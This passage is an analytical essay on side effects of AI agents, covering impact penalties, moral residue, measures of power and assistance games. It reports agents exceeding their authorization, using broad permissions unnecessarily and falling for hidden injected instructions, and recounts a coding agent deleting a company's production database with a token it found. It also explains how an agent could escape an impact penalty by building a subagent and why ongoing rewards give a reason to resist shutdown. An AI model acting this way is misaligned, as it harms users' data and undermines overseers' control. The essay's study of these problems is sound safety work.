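In the first row, closing the door wastes effort because it doesn't remove the penalty of 10 for opening it. A larger λ doesn't help. With λ at 100, the totals would be 1,000 for leaving the door open and 1,001 for closing it. The second row is worse because closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, which counts as another change of 10. This penalizes the agent once for endangering the vase and again for saving it. Only the baseline from the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, since it still compares the world with one in which nobody opened it.

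Krakovna gives a more dangerous version in a 2020 post that Flo, a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter*, summarized. A self-driving car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps its speed by default. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent was already penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so running the light adds no further penalty, while braking would probably incur a new one.

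A better forecast only partly solves this problem. Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts for assuming that the agent never acts again. An agent considering a jump cannot include its landing in the forecast, so the jump looks more harmful than it is. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. An agent that plans to close the door would then receive no penalty for the vase when it opens the door. But if it reconsiders once it is outside, the penalty is still 1 for closing the door and 0 for walking away. The agent therefore needs to stick to its plan, compare the world with a time before it opened the door, or store a record that the door is still its responsibility.

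### Which effects to undo

The inaction baseline from the start handles the door correctly and the conveyor belt incorrectly, while the last-step baseline does the reverse. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the baseline from the start and rely on the task reward to protect the rescued vase. Instead of earning a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt, the agent could earn 1 for every step the vase is whole. As long as that reward is larger than the penalty per step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

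Lindner and colleagues object to this solution for three reasons. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm the finished work does. Many tasks, such as keeping a building warm, are never complete. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Krakovna's post also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase off the belt, so putting it back would count as damage. The agent on its way to the shop earns nothing until it arrives, so its baseline still starts inside the house and the agent has a reason to close the door. This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent also earned a reward for picking up a parcel from the doorstep, the baseline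 would restart while the door was open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it.

Lindner and colleagues propose a more general test, under which an agent should undo effects that were only instrumental to the task, such as the open door, and keep those that follow from completing it, such as the unbroken vase. They also sketch a version that uses a causal graph, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The agent must leave alone whatever the goal state causes, and may offset anything else. The open door doesn't result from the agent's arrival at the shop, so the agent may close it. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must not put it back.

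This test works well for errands, but it has several weaknesses:

- It needs a distinct goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks that earn rewards bit by bit.
- It protects harmful results along with good ones. If a robot's goal is to put a heavy box on a shelf and the shelf then starts to give way, the collapse is a result of reaching the goal. Read literally, the test tells the robot not to interfere.
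- Some means have to stay in place. A robot that plugs in a freezer to make ice should not unplug it once the ice has formed, although the plug was only a means. The test would have to forbid indirect interference with the goal as well.
- It takes no account of how much time has passed.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) think that an agent should often undo temporary changes soon after making them, as when a robot closes a door after fetching groceries. But undoing changes from long ago can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. For example, a software agent might make a temporary copy of a database while moving it to a new server. Deleting the copy that afternoon is sensible, but a year later a colleague's monthly report may depend on it, so the agent should ask before deleting it.

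Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. Within this window, the agent has a reason to close doors, but it still has a reason to undo finished work, and it ignores damage that appears after the window ends. They find this tolerable because short-term offsetting is often useful and even the unwanted kind may not be very harmful. That seems reasonable for a household robot, but less so for a software agent that schedules a deletion job to run after the window ends.

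Another approach is to tell the agent what its earlier actions have caused. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of another, absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and lowered the success rate of the teams that asked for help by the same amount. The paper then tested automatic reports of later errors, like the tests programmers run on new code. One version listed every file edited in the last round if there were any errors, and the other identified the exact code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. This requires a test that detects the damage, which is often available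 for software but not for physical spaces such as living rooms.

### What an agent owes after a justified side effect

Offsetting assumes that the agent can restore the previous state, but often it can only repair the damage imperfectly. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that installs a routine software update from a compromised server. The update adds the computer to a network that attacks other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program, restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk and start again. The more thorough repairs may also destroy work unrelated to the attack.

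The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons in which people judged pairs of repair plans for such incidents. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but they often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people judged independently, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers trained a model on these judgments to choose among an agent's candidate plans. Over 50 test tasks, the agent using this model scored 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons out of three. The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm. It ranks repairs but doesn't determine whether the agent is obliged to make one.

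Philosophers have studied that question for human beings. A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies when someone has violated another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples such as apologizing to a friend you have hurt, or paying a fine for returning a library book late.

Such duties are surprisingly hard to express in formal logic. Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in a short 1963 paper, *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out his example as four sentences, where O means "it ought to be that", g means that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and t means that he tells them he is coming:

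1. Jones ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

All four sentences could easily be true together, yet 1 and 2 imply O(t), that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, does not allow both. If we drop the rule against conflicting obligations, a single conflict in the usual systems implies that everything is obligatory. Many proposed solutions also imply that a person ought both to keep a promise and to apologize for breaking it, which philosophers call the *pragmatic oddity*.

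One natural solution is to take account of time. On Monday you ought to keep your promise for Friday, but if you have broken it by Saturday, you ought to apologize. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* develops such a logic, which distinguishes what a person ought to do under some condition from what they actually ought to do at a given time. *On Chisholm's paradox* concludes that our duties depend on the best world we can still reach, not on a perfect one. An agent that has broken a vase should likewise look for the best state it can still reach, which may be very different from any baseline in which the vase is whole.

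An agent may wrongly treat its own future misconduct as a fixed fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if facts alone can create duties, someone who is going to behave badly becomes obliged to do slightly less bad things. An agent that expects to leave the door open might conclude that it ought to put a cushion under the vase, when it ought to close the door. The last-step baseline has a similar flaw because it treats the open door as settled while the agent can still close it. A duty to repair should replace the original duty only when the agent can no longer fulfil the original.

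Timing may not resolve every version of the paradox. Thomason and a co-author argue that it has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how "ought" depends on context. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won 2021) distinguishes "ought" as a standing rule from "ought" as a judgment about a particular case. The rule that people should pay for what they break holds even if nobody breaks anything, but the judgment that Jones should pay depends on what Jones has done.

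Contrary-to-duty obligations apply after someone has done wrong, but a side effect can be justified. Suppose a robot has to knock over a neighbour's vase to reach someone who is choking. All things considered, it has violated no duty, but does it or its owner still owe the neighbour anything?

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that moral conflicts can leave something behind even when a person chooses correctly. Deciding that one of two conflicting beliefs is true gives us a reason to abandon the other, but acting on one of two conflicting duties does not show that the other was never a duty. Philosophers call what remains *moral residue*, and the encyclopedia entry *Moral Dilemmas* counts remorse, apology and compensation as part of it.

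Some philosophers use moral residue to argue that there are genuine moral dilemmas. As Nair (2015) summarizes the argument in *Moral dilemmas*, guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise, and after some hard choices guilt is appropriate whatever the person did. Therefore, in those cases, the person ought to have acted otherwise whichever option they chose. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, rejects genuine dilemmas, which he defines as situations where an agent does something wrong, and deserves blame or guilt, no matter what she does.

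The usual reply to the argument from guilt is that people in these cases should feel regret instead. *Ethical dilemma* explains that regret does not require having done anything wrong. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, goes further and disputes the assumption that guilt, remorse and regret are all appropriate responses to acting in a dilemma.

Whoever is right about guilt, the neighbour can deserve an explanation and a new vase even though the robot was right to break the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites a similar case from Socrates, in which a man borrows a weapon from a friend who then loses his mind. The man does nothing wrong by refusing to return it, and he has no reason to feel guilty. But the weapon still belongs to his friend, and he should give it back if his friend recovers.

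An impact penalty gives the robot no reason to compensate the neighbour. Paying for the original vase leaves it broken, and a penalty that counts every change adds the payment to the robot's total impact. If the broken vase counts for 10 and the payment for 2, the robot's penalty is 12 if it compensates the neighbour and 10 if it doesn't. Its designers would have to give it a separate reason to compensate people, or leave that decision to its owner and require the robot to report the damage.

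## What greater power to act changes

A robot that breaks a neighbor's vase leaves its owner with a small debt. A software agent that is no more careless but has an administrator's password can delete a company's customer records in one step, and its owner may never be able to make up for the loss. The software agent has more *action power*, which is how much an agent can bring about given its abilities, tools, permissions and resources.

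### Two ways to measure action power

One way is to ask how well an agent could do at many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted total of reward R that the agent could collect starting from s if it pursued R perfectly, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step.

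Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 0.9 for nine states and 0.99 for 99.

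An older measure, *empowerment*, is the most information an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens later. In a deterministic environment, an agent that can reach two states after a given number of steps has one bit of empowerment, and an agent that can reach four has two bits. By this measure, the button that cuts power to a million houses provides one bit, the same as a light switch. POWER has the same flaw if each state's reward is drawn independently at random, because it then depends only on the number and arrangement of the states. It can distinguish the button from a light switch only if the distribution includes goals for which cutting power to a million houses matters more than turning off one lamp.

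Turner and colleagues give cases where POWER matches intuition and empowerment doesn't, but they also show that POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals used to measure it. If the only goal in that distribution is to be shut down, an agent has the most POWER when it is off.

A practical way to measure an agent's power to act is to list its tools, permissions and credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, since nobody can compute POWER for an agent on an office network. In the formal model, each of these gives the agent new actions and lets it reach everything those actions can lead to. An agent can therefore become more powerful by getting more access or by getting better at using the access it has.

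### Does tracking have to grow with power?

The argument that more powerful agents need to track more consequences is that, as an agent's power grows, each action can have more side effects, more of them happen far from the task, and more of them are irreversible. An agent that keeps tracking the same few things will therefore miss more and more. But a more powerful agent may also be better at predicting and repairing damage, in which case it might need no extra tracking.

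POWER supports the first premise only weakly, because it measures the best an agent could do, not everything the agent might do by mistake. Going from nine reachable states to 99 raises POWER from 0.9 to 0.99, but the agent could then end up in eleven times as many states.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* offers more direct evidence by measuring an agent's *blast radius*, meaning how far the damage spreads when something goes wrong. The researchers attacked agents in simulated email, document and code systems, for example by hiding malicious instructions in what the agents read. They scored the damage by how sensitive the affected resource was, what the action did to it, how far the effects spread and how hard recovery would be. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents each fell for 20% of the attacks, but one did 89 times as much damage as the other. The exact ratio depends on how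 the four factors are weighted, and results from attacks may not apply to accidents. Still, the pilot shows that an agent's failure rate can be a poor guide to how much harm it does.

Better prediction can certainly help. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for agents that repair networks of online services. Before the agent acts, GuardedAct simulates the action a and estimates its blast radius as

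B(a) = Σₛ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three links of the one the agent wants to change. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated period in which the service is much slower or produces many more errors. If an action disrupts a service of weight 0.8 for half the period and one of weight 0.1 for all of it, B is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Three links seem to be enough, since effects further away made up less than 2% of the disruption in a pilot study.

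However, the formula only counts the kinds of damage its designers had in mind. A backup store gets hardly any traffic, so its weight is close to 0, and an action that erased every backup would also score close to 0. An agent's predictions also have to improve as fast as its power grows, or it will miss more side effects. An agent that foresees 90% of an action's 5 possible side effects misses 0.5 on average, while one that foresees 98% of 100 misses 2.

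The second premise is that more side effects happen far from the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as passwords. One agent corrupted and then deleted a settings file while installing a software component, and the user lost all their server configurations and access tokens. An agent that can only write to the project folder cannot damage files elsewhere, so this kind of damage requires broader access, though these figures don't show that it becomes more common as power grows. The study also found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognize what a command had done to the files, which is a problem for anyone who relies on prediction.

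Turner and colleagues prove a result relevant to the third premise. If rewards range from b to c, and an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 0.01. The agent therefore cannot reliably undo in one step an action that changes its POWER by more than 0.01. Being switched off, which can reduce POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, is an example.

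This connects irreversibility with large *changes* in power, not with having a lot of it. A powerful agent may have more ways to undo things, such as access to backups. Whether an effect is reversible can also depend on how the agent brings it about. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread from April 2026, a customer of the hosting company Railway had deleted a storage volume through the company's API, the interface that programs use to give it commands. An employee replied that this deletion was immediate and permanent. If the customer had used Railway's website instead, they would have had 48 hours to recover the volume.

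An agent can also do damage by repairing something that isn't broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how language-model agents damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one of its test tasks, a project has correctly moved to a newer version of the software it runs on, but a supposed contract then requires the old, unsupported version. An agent that accepts this requirement will undo a good change, and an agent with more access could undo more of them.

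The objection is most convincing for power that comes from ability, because an agent that gets better at acting probably gets better at predicting too. It is much less convincing for power that comes from access, because a password lets an agent do more without helping it predict the consequences. An agent should therefore track more as it gains access, especially to things it cannot restore. Whether it should also track more as its ability grows depends on how well its predictions keep up.

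### Penalizing gains in power, and how to escape the penalty

An agent may also acquire power for itself. AUP discourages this because it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 10 from each if it did nothing. If it obtains a password that raises both to 15, the penalty is λ · (5 + 5)/20 = 0.5λ. The penalty is the same if it locks itself out of a system and both fall to 5. It is also the same if one rises to 15 and the other falls to 5, even though the average, which POWER measures, stays at 10.

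Stuart Armstrong objects that an agent can escape this penalty by building another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains the objection with a robot in a gridworld. The robot's task is to press a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. Nearby are the parts of a second robot, the *subagent*. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot can proceed as follows:

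1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The robot could still walk straight to the red button, so its ability to reach that button hasn't changed and there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the robot wants done.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. The subagent cannot get in the way for two turns, so there is still no penalty.
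4. It does nothing from then on. This baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so the subagent can do as it likes.

When the baseline is inaction from the start, the trick works less well. The subagent can walk close to the red button without a penalty, because the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve. But the first robot has to give up control. If it could shout "go south!" and have the subagent obey, the red button would be one step away for the first robot too, and it would be penalized for this gain in power.

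Losses of power are harder to hide from the penalty than gains. If the robot gives the subagent its only pair of legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalized, unless the subagent still obeys it. An agent can therefore use a subagent to become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. This undermines AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP is meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability penalizes only losses.

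The subagent is one example of a more general problem. Because the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that made itself unable to turn could walk past the red button without gaining the ability to press it.

One possible fix is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. Building a subagent that makes the task easier would then count as a gain in power. But once the subagent exists, the original agent can still avoid further penalties by doing nothing.

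It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the example has only one auxiliary goal and a robot that knows exactly how its penalty works. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to keep the robot's ability to pursue each of them almost constant. Armstrong expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent could manage this, but the gridworld doesn't demonstrate it. A software agent, however, can start a second agent or schedule a job with one command, so anything that tracks its effects has to include what those processes do.

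### How agents use the access they have

Current language-model agents get most of their power from the access people give them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents use more access than they need. They gave eleven models 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also read the user's email and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, for instance because of a connection error.

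Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The scoring is a little strict, since an agent that has seen two tools fail might reasonably expect the third to fail too, but a connection error is no reason to think that a task needs administrator permissions.

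Part of the trouble may be that agents don't notice how much power a tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. These labels reduced unnecessary use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or about half, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. In the best case, combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege raised the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a broad tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

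An agent can also use its permitted tools to do things its user didn't ask for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases of this and developed them into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer but also posts the user's private code there. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort. They ran each in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 6,864 runs.

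The agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, effort level and harness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. This probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had overstepped and included some pressure to overstep in each one. But they counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

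Several of their findings bear on whether ability brings restraint:

- **Reasoning effort** made almost no difference. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- **Success at the task** was unrelated to overstepping across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. This is weaker evidence, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks and there was little variation to compare.
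- **Ordinary pressures** led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did, at 23.5% against 17.6% in matched pairs of tasks. Defenses against attackers would not prevent most of this.
- **Harm** made no clear difference. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would directly cause harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort level and type of work. It doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since some tasks may both prompt a question and give agents less reason to overstep. But asking takes little effort, and the simulated user in these tests refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed.

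### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use to manage their bookings. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command,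 and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026).

The backups that Railway kept in the same volume disappeared too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

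On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps backups at another site in case of disasters, as the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

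Crane gave the agent far more power than he meant to, though he and Railway disagree about why. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones were available but that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which to choose.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. But the agent certainly could have made a better prediction. It acted without information available in Railway's documentation, which stated that deleting a volume through the API was permanent and that wiping a volume deleted its backups.

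A penalty on gains in power would probably not have stopped the agent from picking up the token. POWER and AUP both measure what an agent could achieve if it pursued a goal perfectly, and a perfect agent could have found the token at any time. By this standard, the agent already had the power to delete the database before it opened the file. The deletion would have brought a penalty only if the agent had predicted that it would affect the live system. To know how powerful an agent is, its owner has to check every credential the agent can reach, including those it was not meant to use.

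An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, and the show could not air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made on the website already could be. An agent with the same token could still delete the same volume, and the deletion would become permanent unless somebody noticed and undid it within those two days.

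## Whether planning under uncertain goals already covers side effects

An impact penalty compensates for a reward function that leaves things out. An agent might not need one if its designers gave it a probability distribution over the goals people might have, instead of a single reward function. This *goal uncertainty* can be enough to save the vase. Suppose the robot in the living room assigns a 5% probability to its user valuing the vase as much as the delivery. Breaking the vase then lowers expected value by about 0.05, while the shorter route adds less than 0.02, so the robot takes the detour. It reaches this decision by ordinary planning, without a baseline or a λ.

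If planning under uncertain goals works in general, the objective doesn't need an extra term for side effects. An agent with realistic doubts about its goal would already avoid changes it might regret, and would ask when asking takes little effort.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both of their actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it while watching the human. The robot should learn to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it sees that people want coffee in the morning, for example, it should learn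 to make them coffee.

In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the robot has no idea what θ is, it expects a value of 45 from making only one kind and 50 from making both, so it makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples may conclude that the human much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth only 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes the mixture, worth 50. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function has no term for either.

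Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state. Here the hidden part is θ. The robot can act optimally knowing only the current state and its own belief about θ. This formalizes the claim that good planning is enough, but the state must include anything the robot has left unfinished, such as an open door.

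Goal uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to ask. Suppose a software agent thinks that deleting an old backup is worth 2 to the user with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Deleting it is worth −0.4 on average, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a user who knows the answer is worth 1.6. But if the agent is certain that the deletion is worth 2, and the user wrongly refuses one time in ten, asking is worth 1.8 and deleting without asking is worth 2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves more generally that if people sometimes make mistakes, an agent will stay under their supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

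### When the agent learns its goal later

Often nobody can answer the agent's questions when it has to act. Turner describes goal-setting as a game of several rounds, in which designers write a reward function, see what the agent does with it, and then correct it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) turned this into an assistance game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The human reveals the complete reward function at a random step t. Until then, the agent learns nothing about the function, and it cannot influence when the correction comes. A ride-hailing driver between customers is in a similar position, and does well to wait within easy reach of many likely passengers.

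The prospect of learning more matters even when the agent's current beliefs favor neither option. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the vase whole or smashed, and the outcome is worth 1 if the vase ends up the way the user wants and 0 otherwise. If the agent will never find out what the user wants, its expected value is 1/2 whatever it does. If it will find out, leaving the vase alone for now has an expected value of 1, because the agent can still smash it later, while smashing it now has an expected value of only 1/2.

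Theorem 2.7 extends this to any environment. If the agent follows a policy until step t and then pursues the true goal perfectly, its expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ, γ)]

R̄(s) is the reward for state s, averaged over the goals the agent considers possible. POWER, which measures how well an agent could do at many different goals, uses the same distribution over goals. Until the correction, the agent cannot tailor its behavior to the true goal, so only the average reward matters. After the correction, it can pursue that goal as well as its state allows. The best policy therefore balances average reward now against the ability to serve many goals later.

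The problem becomes simpler if the correction arrives with the same probability p at every step. Let V̄(s) be the average, over possible goals, of the most the agent could earn from state s if it knew the goal. With probability p, the agent learns the goal and can expect V̄(s). Otherwise it collects R̄(s) and faces the same choice one step later, in state s′. Its expected total W(s) is therefore

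W(s) = p · V̄(s) + (1 − p) · (R̄(s) + γW(s′))

This is the equation for an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ, which is the content of Theorem 2.9. The result is useful because ordinary Markov decision processes are much easier to solve than POMDPs.

For example, let γ be 0.75, and suppose an agent can either delete a server's old logs or keep them. Deleting them leads to a dead end that earns 1 per step whatever the user wants, for a total of 4. Keeping them earns only 0.8 per step on average. But once the agent knows what the user wants, it can use the logs to earn 1.4 per step from the next step on, so V̄ is 0.8 + 3 × 1.4 = 5. The two states then compare as follows:

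- dead end: R′ = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 4 = 1 + 3p;
- flexible state: R′ = (1 − p) · 0.8 + p · 5 = 0.8 + 4.2p.

The agent keeps the logs if p is above 1/6, which means that it expects to wait less than six steps for the correction.

Turner and colleagues also show, in Proposition 3.3, that the same policy maximizes R̄(s) minus a penalty for lost future value, with p/(1 − p) in place of λ. At p = 1/6, this factor is 0.2. The agent loses 1 unit of future value by entering the dead end instead of the flexible state, so the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the extra reward for deleting the logs. On this account, the size of λ depends on how soon someone is likely to correct the agent.

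The objective also handles both the open door and the conveyor belt, where the two inaction baselines each got one case wrong. If the robot leaves the door open, the vase breaks and the robot can then serve fewer goals, so it has a reason to close the door even after it has gone outside. A vase it has rescued from the belt is more useful whole than broken, so it has no reason to put the vase back. Both results follow from valuing each state for what the agent can still do from there. The baseline in Proposition 3.3 only subtracts an amount that the agent cannot change.

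### Tests on a thousand random goals

Turner and colleagues used this framework to evaluate AUP, the penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. They tested it in two gridworlds. In Options, the agent can irreversibly push a box into a corner, and in Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing its real goal. Its score was the reward for those steps plus the most it could still earn afterwards.

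Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In Options, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty on 780 of them, with a median lead of 10.27. In Damage, it won on only 493, and the median difference was −0.03. Its average lead there was still 1.22, because it won by more than it lost. The researchers did not know why the two worlds gave such different results.

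Another test used a goal that rewards reaching the target square and subtracts 2 for causing the side effect. AUP led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage on this goal, and trailed by only 2 and 20 points on its exact opposite. An agent that has not yet pushed the box into the corner can still do so if that turns out to be what people want.

These large leads are not surprising, since Turner and colleagues had designed AUP to pass such tests. They also tried a variant that adds up gains and losses of ability with their signs, so that it penalizes only a net gain, and it produced the same behavior as AUP. Under Theorem 2.7, however, a net gain in ability is a benefit. Since penalizing that benefit worked just as well in the two gridworlds, the results provide little evidence about which penalty the theory supports.

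### What the caution depends on

If the correction never comes, p is 0 and R′ is the average reward. The agent then deletes the logs. It does the same if p is 0.01, since the dead end scores 1.03 and the flexible state 0.842. The average reward can still produce some caution, as with the robot that gave its user a 5% chance of valuing the vase. But the agent has less reason to keep options open as supervision becomes rarer. An agent whose owner never checks its work would be less careful than one whose owner checks every hour, and most owners would want the opposite.

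The agent's behavior also depends on which goals it considers possible. If none of them involves vases, the agent breaks the vase. Making every state an equally likely goal doesn't solve the problem. The unfiltered future-task bonus is approximately this special case of Theorem 2.9, and it gave the agent a reason to keep the sushi from the hungry person. A good distribution over goals would give most of its weight to those in which the person gets lunch, but whoever chooses it has to know that people like lunch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify in practice, and they suspect that existing side-effect methods work reasonably well without an accurate one.

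In the largest recent experiment, which had a good source of goals, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025, *AssistanceZero*) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, learned to build little or nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. The new method plans using separate predictions of the person's actions and the rewards. With its help, a simulated person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200, and the completed share of the house rose from 70.8% to 79.8%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions.

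The assistant even repaired its own mistakes. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. Nobody had given it a separate rule about repair, so this is good evidence for the view that planning can be enough. But the setting favored planning. The reward counted every block in the grid, so the goal left nothing out. The possible goals came from a collection of houses that people had already built, and a household robot has no such collection of finished living rooms. The assistant could also remove any block it misplaced, whereas a robot that breaks a vase can't undo the damage.

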